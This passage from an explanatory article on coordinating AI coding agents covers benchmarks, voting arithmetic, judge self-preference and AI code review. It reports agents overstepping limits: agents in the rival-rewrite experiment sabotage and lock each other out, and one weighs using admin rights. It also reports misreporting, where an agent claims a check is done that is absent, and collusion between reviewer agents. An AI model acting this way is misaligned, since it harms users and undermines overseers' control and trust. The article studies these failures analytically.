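Muku also tested live agents, in a scenario much like the billing example. One agent renamed an invoice's amount field and changed it from dollars to whole cents, while another wrote code to add up invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged result worked in 15 of 15 runs with the planner and in none of 15 under either alternative. With the planner, OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex succeeded in 5 of 5 runs and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 3 of 5. But the planner gave the second agent the exact new format, while the detector only warned vaguely that a teammate might be editing something, so the experiment can't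 separate the benefit of scheduling from the benefit of better information. Xia, Wu and Park's tests, in which a short description of a change prevented most failures, suggest that much of the benefit came from the information.

The bigger obstacle in a real project is that Muku wrote each task's file list by hand, whereas an agent often discovers which files it needs only while working. If the discounts turn out to require changing the tax calculator, and A's list left that file out, the schedule no longer guarantees anything. The planner also doesn't revise its schedule as the work changes. None of five live agents edited a file that the planner had told them to leave alone, which is encouraging, but that test involved one shared file and an obvious boundary.

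After its trouble with locks, Cursor also moved to planners. Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a system in which planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides after each cycle whether the project is complete. Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project this way, and they produced more than a million lines of code. That output shows that the system can operate at that size, but it is little indication of the code's quality.

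### Messages between teammates

Agents without a planner can try to divide the work between themselves. A might write "I am changing `invoice_total` so that it returns euros. Please leave lines 40 to 60 to me", and the software would put that message into B's next prompt. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each add one feature to the same version of the code. Software developers wrote the features and checked that a joint solution passes all the tests, but in 77.3% of tasks the separate reference solutions conflict. Each agent sees only its own feature, works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. Afterwards the benchmark merges the two sets of edits, uses a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences, and runs both features' tests on the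 result.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass. If the agents succeeded or failed independently, 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured decline was steeper, so the agents seem to have interfered with each other, though the sample was small and came from only three sets of features.

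The agents used the message tool for up to 20% of their steps. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but the pairs were no more successful than pairs that could not communicate. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the line numbers but never discussed which parameter values to use, so their edits merged but the program failed. Early plans helped agents agree on where to edit. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent's first message contained a plan and 51.5% when it did not, and the difference appeared at nearly every level of difficulty.

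Khatua's team also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had explained its plan and the other carried on as if that work would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent, for instance, promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner was working on a separate copy and could not verify the report. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate at all, such as when one did not answer a direct question. In successful runs, agents more often made exact commitments that both sides confirmed, but such runs were rare.

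### Agents that serve different programmers

CooperBench's agents know that they are teammates, but in a large company, the sales team may give agent A one request and the accounts team may give agent B another, without either team knowing about the other's. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of requests to study this situation. In 70 "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code have to agree on an interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. In 85 "contradictory" pairs, both agents must change the same code, and no mechanical merge of their separate solutions works. The label "contradictory" is slightly misleading, because one careful solution can satisfy both requests. In a pair from the automation tool Ansible, for example, A tightens the rules for valid variable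 names while B adds an option to accept names containing dots. Each agent wrote a correct version of the function, but no combination of the two passed the tests.

The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs and counted how often the final code met both requests.

| How the agents worked | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
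| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |
| At once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| At once, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% |
| At once, with messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| At once, with inboxes and instructions to settle each change first | 32% | 77% |
| At once, with messages and the other agent's request | 56% | 83% |

Six other combinations of model and software showed the same pattern, with averages falling from 60% to 19% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones. Telling Opus 4.8 only that another agent existed produced gains small enough to be due to chance. The inboxes worked better than the shared file on these pairs, but that difference could also be due to chance. On contradictory pairs, agents with inboxes used 2.23 times as many tokens as the single agent.

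Unlike the agents in CooperBench, these agents usually discussed the code that both needed to change. They did so in 88% of conversations on contradictory pairs. But they tended to check for messages only at the start and end of their work, so they left about a third of their messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. Some pairs of agents agreed on a sound joint design and still failed, in some cases because each agent left the merging to the other.

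The last row of the table suggests that the agents had needed to know each other's requests. When they did, they named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of conversations on contradictory pairs, and merge conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. Runs with a named owner succeeded 61% of the time, against 29% of those without, although the second figure seems to be based on only seven or eight runs. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which may satisfy both programmers but doesn't really divide the work.

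Taking turns brought the success rate close to that of a single agent and used about as many tokens as working simultaneously. But agents have to wait for each other, which becomes impractical when hundreds of programmers share a repository. They can also overwrite each other's work. On contradictory pairs, the second agent removed at least half of the first one's new lines in 23% of hand-offs. Overall, Mediratta and colleagues found that showing agents the history of edits doubled the rate of such overwriting, from 15% to 30%. Agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them, although the researchers had expected the history to help.

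Neither benchmark measures how often agents conflict in practice, because Khatua's team designed features to overlap and Mediratta's team discarded every contradictory pair that a simple merge could solve. The 16% therefore estimates how well two agents do when they are unaware of each other and their requests conflict. Most pairs of requests in a real project will not conflict. In ordinary repositories, Xu and colleagues found conflicts in about a fifth of overlapping pull requests from the same product.

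### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic tested larger groups on a task with no prepared collisions. It gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents a repository, a forum and 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the browser, and it tried five models. The share of pull requests that the agents merged fell as the swarms grew, and fell steeply with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, the Sonnet agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus agents opened 980, and both groups closed few of them. Many of the pull requests conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

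The newer models merged most of what they opened. To see whether they were working together, Anthropic also measured code sharing. If $p_f$ is the proportion of file $f$ that an agent wrote, others wrote $1 - p_f$, and the agent's score is the average of that amount over all files, weighted by its own contribution:

$$S = \frac{\sum_f p_f\,(1 - p_f)}{\sum_f p_f}$$

An agent that wrote 90% of the invoice generator and 20% of the tax calculator would score $(0.09 + 0.16)/1.1$, or about 0.23. An agent that worked only on files no other agent edited would score 0.

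Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an early model of Anthropic's most capable line, had low scores. Their agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents both merged a high share of their pull requests and worked on files with others, and their code sharing was high only by comparison with the other models. Agents that stay out of each other's files avoid most textual conflicts but not semantic ones, and two agents may each write their own version of the same function. Agents can therefore merge a high share of their pull requests and still produce a poor program. All the games were poor, whichever model built them.

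Anthropic also varied the instructions, giving agents fixed roles in some swarms and having a chief executive agent assign the work in others. Neither made much difference, so putting an agent in charge is evidently not enough. Muku's planner had accurate lists of files to work from, which a chief executive agent on a new project lacks.

Sharing a forum worked better when the agents' tasks did not depend on each other. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the folders assigned to the separate agents, and within those folders the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The forum seems to have helped the agents specialise and choose where to search, and a flaw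 that one agent missed did not harm the other agents' work.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of one model struggle to divide work partly because they tend to choose the same parts of it. While working on an early version of this game, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another swarm to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, yet those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

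Agents that react identically also make a shortage worse. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each set up a program that requested a place repeatedly, up to 30 times a second, which seems sensible for a single agent. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Copies that want the same lock at once have the same reason to keep asking. The owner can have the software hand out tasks, or make each agent wait a random time before it asks again, so that the result does not depend on copies of one model deciding differently. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on common rules, but says its success would depend on their instructions and on the model. It also expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

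### Other uses of the same channel

Agents that can use a forum or an inbox to divide work ("I will take the tax calculator if you take the invoices") can also use it to collude ("I will approve yours if you approve mine"). The wording may not reveal which they are doing. In Anthropic's pricing game, where the sellers were supposed to compete, one agent offered to "coordinate who covers which niches", which would have been a helpful message in a codebase.

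An owner who closes every channel between agents loses a lot, since agents that knew nothing of each other did worst in Mediratta's tests. But much of what agents need to exchange would fit in a short form: who owns a file, what a function will return, whether a task is finished. Free conversation added little to this in CooperBench and only somewhat more in Mediratta's study. It therefore seems sensible to have agents make claims in a fixed format, in a log that people can read, with each entry signed by the agent that made it. Such a log would make an improper agreement easier to trace but would not rule one out, because agents that can see each other's claims can adjust to them without sending anything a reader would recognise as an offer.

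## Choosing between proposals that cannot both stand

Better communication won't resolve a conflict between two agents whose principals want opposite things. In the dispute between sales and accounts over rounding, agent A has orders to round down and agent B has orders to round to the nearest cent. An invoice of 59.978 euros becomes 59.97 under A's rule and 59.98 under B's. Each pull request passes its own tests and each agent understands the other's position, but the service needs one rounding rule.

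The company should first check that the two proposals exclude each other. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, a single agent that saw both requests often wrote code that satisfied both, even though the separate solutions to those requests conflicted. Here the service might round down for some customers and not for others. If the company wants one rule for everyone, it needs to know whether A and B disagree about a fact or about a goal. Evidence can settle whether tax law permits rounding down. If the law permits both methods, more evidence won't help, and someone has to decide whose preference to follow.

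### Six rules and what they reward

| Rule | What it rewards | How an agent can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| First accepted wins | Speed | Submit a rough version early and finish it later |
| Priority by role | Rank | Present ordinary work as part of a higher-ranking task |
| An owner decides | Persuading the owner | Describe the benefits and leave out the costs |
| A model judges | Matching the judge's preferences | Write for the judge instead of the user |
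| Agents vote | Number of supporters | Start more copies, or trade votes |
| Agents negotiate | Bargaining strength | Refuse to yield, or propose a test it expects to win |

By default, a repository follows the rule "first accepted wins." If agent A's pull request merges first and agent B's now conflicts with main, B has to adapt its change or give up. This takes little effort and does no harm when the choice hardly matters, such as between two good names for a function. But when the agents' goals conflict, the faster agent wins for no good reason. The result may not last either, because B can submit a new change that reverses A's. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler with nobody actively directing them, and at times they fixed the same bug and overwrote each other's changes. Those agents shared a goal, and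 agents with opposed goals have more reason to overwrite each other's work.

Priority by role suits conflicts of goals better, because the company can decide in advance that accounts outranks sales on anything that affects an invoice. The ranking has to be built into the software as well as the prompt. When Anthropic appointed a chief executive agent in its game-building swarms, the results barely changed. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent blog post, attributes this to the chief executive being only a role in a prompt, with no power to cancel work or control budgets. That is plausible, but Anthropic says little about the agent's powers except that other agents were told to take assignments from it.

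An owner who decides each case can weigh things that nobody wrote down, such as a promise the sales team made to a large customer. But an owner with hundreds of pull requests to settle will read the summaries and skip the code, so the agent that writes the more persuasive summary wins. It helps to send the owner only real conflicts of goals and to show both proposals side by side, with the invoices each would produce.

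A judge model can handle far more cases than a person. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, an arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each reported flaw was new and valid, which is a question of fact. The right rounding rule depends on the company's policy, and a judge that isn't given one will decide by whatever preferences it acquired in training.

A judge model is not neutral between authors, even on questions of fact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of each provider's most accurate model as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when they matched its own. It overrated models from its own provider most. It also underrated models better than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were mistaken.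 If A runs on the judge's model and B does not, A has an advantage that neither agent arranged.

The order of the options can also affect the verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models to choose the better of two answers, and all nine leaned towards the one labelled A despite a warning in the prompt. A company can reduce the effect by asking the judge again with the order reversed and sending the case to a person if the verdict changes.

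### The arithmetic of a vote

The case for voting goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than wrong and that they err independently. Suppose three agents vote on whether tax law permits rounding down, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

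$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three independent voters is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. But if the three always err together, their majority is right only 80% of the time, so the company gains nothing by paying for the other two votes.

Most groups fall somewhere between those cases. To see where, count a correct vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If each of $n$ voters is right with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two votes is $r$, then the average vote has the variance

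$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

With independent voters, the bracket equals 1. Correlation makes the average less steady, as if fewer people had voted. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number of voters by asking how many independent votes would have the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Ten voters with $r = 0.5$ therefore count as $10/5.5$, or about 1.8. The formula comes from survey sampling, where it corrects for interviewing people who are likely to answer alike, such as neighbours. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds $1/r$.

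| Correlation $r$ | 3 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, and converting it into the accuracy of a majority requires a further assumption. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the vote count by a normal distribution. For ten voters who are each right 80% of the time, with $r = 0.5$, the majority is then right about 84% of the time. But the same correlation can arise in different ways. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) assumes that everyone copies a single vote with probability $r$ and otherwise votes independently. Ten independent voters would be right 98% of the time if a coin broke the ties, so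 the majority in this model is right $0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.98$, or 89% of the time, about as often as a majority of three independent voters. Under either assumption, the group does much worse than ten independent voters.

### How correlated models' errors are

Kim and colleagues studied the wrong answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing the best model from each of three providers therefore means choosing models whose remaining mistakes overlap more than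 usual.

Kohli measured the correlation $r$ directly. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.18. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions the best judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. (Nobody knows which judge is best without a set of questions with known answers, so a panel still protects against picking a poor one.)

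When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. This matters in a repository because an owner is most likely to trust a vote without checking further when it is unanimous.

Some of Kohli's items are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people is not always wrong. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering slightly raised the correlation, to 0.46.

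These results weaken the case for mixing model families but don't remove it. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. But Kohli's same-family pairs were different models, such as GPT-4o and its smaller version. Many teams of agents run on copies of one model. Kohli did not test such copies, and they could well be more alike. Anderson's advice to use monitors from another family also concerns agents that turn against their instructions together, not agents that make ordinary mistakes.

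Adding judges has not removed the limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same kinds of question and found that they amounted to 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Choosing the members well helped a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped at most two strong judges that duplicated others for weaker ones that erred differently. Accuracy rose by 0.10 to 1.10 percentage points, while a separate measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%. A company could do the same only if it had past cases with known answers.

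In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting offered no way to identify that model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive.

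*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical range among people is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research. The paper calculates error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had worked independently. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects how hard the questions were. The models are also now old.

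*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) studies a task closer to work on a shared codebase. Five models judged whether software packages involved cryptography, and by the same formula their judgments counted as about 1.6 independent evaluations. The formula uses the correlation between all answers, right or wrong, so five perfect models would count as one because they would always agree. The 1.6 figure therefore doesn't measure how much the models' mistakes overlapped.

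None of these studies asked models to choose between two pull requests, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review. Still, a fourth or fifth model's vote probably adds little. The company would learn more from a check that can be wrong for different reasons than the models, such as running both versions on last month's invoices.

This arithmetic applies only when there is a right answer. When the sales and accounts teams want different things, a vote measures how many agents each team is running, and a team can start ten more copies at little cost. Giving each team one vote prevents this but results in a tie. Voters can also agree on their votes beforehand, which is a risk for any form of approval.

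### When only one voter knows the deciding fact

Voting also goes wrong when the voters haven't shared what they know. Suppose four agents are choosing between the rounding rules. All four know that rounding down would please customers and simplify the code. Only one has read the largest customer's contract, which requires rounding to the nearest cent. If that agent doesn't mention the contract, or the others ignore it, the group chooses the wrong rule.

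Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Consilience* (2026) traces the idea to Stasser and Titus's 1985 work on how groups of people pool information. Researchers build such a task by giving every member facts that favour a wrong option and spreading the facts that favour the right one among individual members. They also give all the facts to a single agent, as *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains. If that agent succeeds where the group fails, the problem lies in the group's discussion, since a single agent can do the reasoning.

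Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind with each model. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted between two options. With Mythos 5, the majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes. With the other models, it did so in 17% to 36%, although single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. These groups did worse than the 50% expected from chance because the facts their members had in common favored the wrong option, and discussion tended to return to those facts.

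Condorcet's argument works in reverse here. If each of three independent voters is right only 30% of the time, their majority is right 21.6% of the time, and adding voters lowers that percentage further. The researchers designed the tasks to mislead, so their results don't measure how often real groups face this problem. But agents in a codebase usually have read different files, and one of them may well be the only one that has read why a line exists.

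Always siding with the lone dissenter would be a mistake. In another Anthropic experiment, a listener had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. A group that accepted every surprising claim would do badly in that setting. It would be safer for each voter to list the facts it relied on, with their sources, before anyone votes, so that the others could check those sources themselves.

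### Three agents with contradictory orders

Anthropic's experiment with three rival rewrites is the most detailed study of agents that have conflicting goals and no rule for choosing between them. Three agents, each on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite the same backend, which ran on a fourth machine. One agent was told to move it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. Researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

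The agents saw each other as saboteurs, and their own sabotage grew more aggressive over the episode. They shut each other out, interfered with each other's programs, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic classified the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent takes away the others' access |
| Passivity | Every agent but one refuses to go on |
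| Truce | All the agents agree to a settlement, by standing down or in some other way |
| No settlement | The conflict continues to the end of the episode |

Anthropic states in its text that 98% of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce, but it shows the other shares only in a chart. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by a company that sells automated code checks, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6 episodes were settled by force, but Anthropic's text does not confirm those numbers. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours, whereas the two older models left dozens unresolved.

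The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. Anthropic counted some episodes as truces even though a Mythos agent had first won by locking the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may resort to force sooner. In a company's real codebase, an hour of lockouts could do lasting damage even if the agent later apologised.

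Whether an agent can use force depends partly on its permissions. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it had full administrator rights and considered removing the others' access. It worried that this might harm real colleagues, but thought that an endless struggle might make the service unusable. An agent that can only submit pull requests could not have removed anyone's access.

### What the truces settled

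Many of the truces were sensible. The agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in their commit messages, removed the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human entitled to make the decision to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers, unlike itself, had behaved with integrity.

In some episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the choice themselves by holding a performance contest and letting the winner keep the codebase. The Rust agent had reasoned that an objective test would be constructive and that Rust would probably win. It called the idea self-serving but principled, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded.

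Performance is a reasonable measure, but any agent that proposes a test has some reason to prefer one it can win. The users might have cared more about which language their staff could read or how long the move would take. The contest left those concerns out, and nobody asked the users whether they agreed with that. The same contest would have been fair if the owner had chosen the measure before the agents knew who would win. The agents could also have run it and sent the results to the owner as a recommendation.

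The independent blog post on the experiment says that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users got nothing they had asked for. If the agents instead reach a truce by stopping to ask a person, all three users' requests remain open. Anthropic's 98% figure combines both kinds of truce without a count of episodes for each, so it can't show how often Mythos 5 served its users well.

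These truces also show a problem with using negotiation to decide which proposals to accept. An agent can bargain properly only if it knows what its principal would give up. The sales team might accept ordinary rounding in exchange for larger discounts, but A cannot agree to that unless the team has said so. A persistent model will tend to win such bargaining, while an accommodating one will make concessions it has no authority to make. Anderson describes the same difficulty in training, where developers want agents to keep to their own task when a group wants something else, but not to pursue it so eagerly that they take extreme action.

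*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends that the owner set some limits that agents cannot renegotiate. Software should halt the work and call a person when agents repeatedly overwrite each other or have contradictory orders. Worker agents should not have administrator rights or decide among themselves whether their work meets the users' requests. The experiment didn't test these measures, but each would have blocked something that went wrong.

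The post is also right that the experiment cannot show how often such conflicts happen. The researchers planted the contradiction, gave the agents extensive powers and used only Claude models. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but it doesn't describe a case.

### The bots of Wikipedia

Wikipedia has a much longer record of automated programs changing the same pages. Its bots are simple scripts that do jobs such as fixing links, and they cannot reason about one another as language-model agents can. When one bot undoes another's edit, Wikipedia calls it a revert. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted these reverts in *Even good bots fight* and treated them as a sign of conflict. Their data covered 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Bot-On-Bot Editing Wars Raging On Wikipedia's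 Pages*.

In the University of Oxford's account of the study, the first revert between two bots took about a month on average, and reverts often continued for years. People often reverted each other within minutes. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that bots are slower because they work through articles systematically and are limited in how often they may edit, and that the disputes lasted so long because people didn't notice the problems soon enough. Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the hostility was surprising because the bots all followed the same rules and worked towards the same goal.

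Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis and rejected its conclusion. They combined the counts with a close reading of the records around the edits to find out what each bot was doing. The overwhelming majority of the supposed fights were routine, productive work. For instance, if editors rename an article and later restore the old name, a bot that repairs links may have to undo the changes another bot made after the first rename. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a summary of the dispute by the university laboratory GroupLens, also notes that several routine jobs require bots to revert each other.

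That explanation also resolves Yasseri's puzzle about why bots with the same goal would fight constantly. Bots that keep pages up to date will naturally undo each other's edits as the pages change. Some conflicts may still have been real, but we can't identify them from a revert count.

The same caution applies to agents in a repository. If agent A adds a discount for a summer sale and agent B removes it in September, the history shows one agent deleting another's work, even though both teams got what they wanted. If A and B reverse each other's changes to a rounding rule every week, the individual edits may look much the same. The owner could tell the two cases apart if each agent recorded why it undid a change and who ordered it.

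## Approval when the reviewers are agents too

Most pull requests that agents write on GitHub have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them, apparently the same set in which Xu and colleagues counted conflicts. In 84.0% of cases, either nobody left a review or only agents did. Of the 12,975 pull requests that received a review, 7,625 (58.8%) had only agents as reviewers. People can read a change without commenting, so they may have looked at more of these pull requests than the record shows.

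GitHub (2026) announced in August that its Copilot reviewer can automatically review pull requests that bots wrote, including those from Copilot's own coding agent. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), an owner can now let Copilot's approval count towards the number a repository requires. The setting is off by default, and new commits cancel the approval, as they would a person's. It is unclear how useful these reviews are. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites research in which authors adopted AI reviewers' suggestions far less often than human ones, and in which agents sped up decisions without reliably improving the review.

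A review protects the owner only if the reviewer might refuse the author's change. Agent C is less likely to refuse A's bad discount code if both run on the same model, because C may make the same mistake. C may also work for the sales team, as A does, and have the same reason to merge the discount. Or C may benefit from approving, for instance if its principal counts finished reviews and approving takes less time than refusing. All this can happen without any agreement between the agents.

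### Judges that prefer their own work

A shared model could also weaken review if models favour text like their own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) with eight current models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that physicians had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them.

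A model that writes good answers should rank them highly, so a high rank alone doesn't show bias. Ansari and colleagues therefore kept the answer fixed and compared the judges. Let $r_{kqj}$ be the place that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, with 1 the best. The self-preference of model $j$ on that question is

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}.$$

If the seven other judges put an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it puts it second, $D$ is 2. The average $D$ was positive for all eight models. Overall, they ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The average was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model.

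Hiding the authors' names made almost no difference to self-preference. On 200 questions judged both ways, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. It also persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses.

The preference extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four older families of open models and never asked a judge to assess its own answers. Each family's candidates still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. Judges could also predict the wording of same-family answers more easily. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

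Much of what researchers have called self-preference may be chance error. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers solves it, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge favoured that one as often. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control. On maths and code, the measured preference fell by about 89%. Most of the models were old or small, though, and the effect did not always disappear in larger ones. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own failing code by 10 percentage points more than another model's.

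Ansari and colleagues did not use this control, but chance poorly explains the results for their strongest models. Random ranking would push good answers down towards the middle. The panel ranked Claude Opus 5's answers best, and Opus itself placed them almost a full position higher than the other judges did. The study has no answer key because physicians have not finished checking the answers. A judge that disagrees with the panel about its own work may sometimes be right.

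C's approval is also closer to a score than a ranking, because C has to decide whether A's change is good enough. Models favored their own answers less consistently when scoring than when ranking. Four of the eight models scored their own answers clearly higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, perhaps because it scores everything harshly, yet it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Self-preference is therefore a clearer danger when a judge chooses between A's proposal and B's than when C approves or refuses a single proposal.

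The remedy depends on the cause. If C prefers familiar text, a reviewer running on a different model should help. If C cannot solve the problem, a different model of the same ability will do no better, and the owner needs a stronger reviewer or a test.

### Reviewers from another model family

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and returned a final program. The researchers then used hidden tests to check whether the program worked.

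| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's reviews improved GPT-5.5's programs, but when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. GPT-5.5 also got most of the improvement by reviewing its own drafts. Claude working alone produced the best result, at about half the cost of having it review GPT-5.5's work. These reviewers rewrote the programs. A reviewer that can only approve or refuse changes cannot break working code, but it can still block it.

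Results in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) suggest that a reviewer's ability matters more than its model family. The study used 30 pieces of code and documentation with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. A lightweight outside model did no better than the model that wrote the material. The comparison is less secure because Song could not confirm that all the records of same-model reviews were unedited output.

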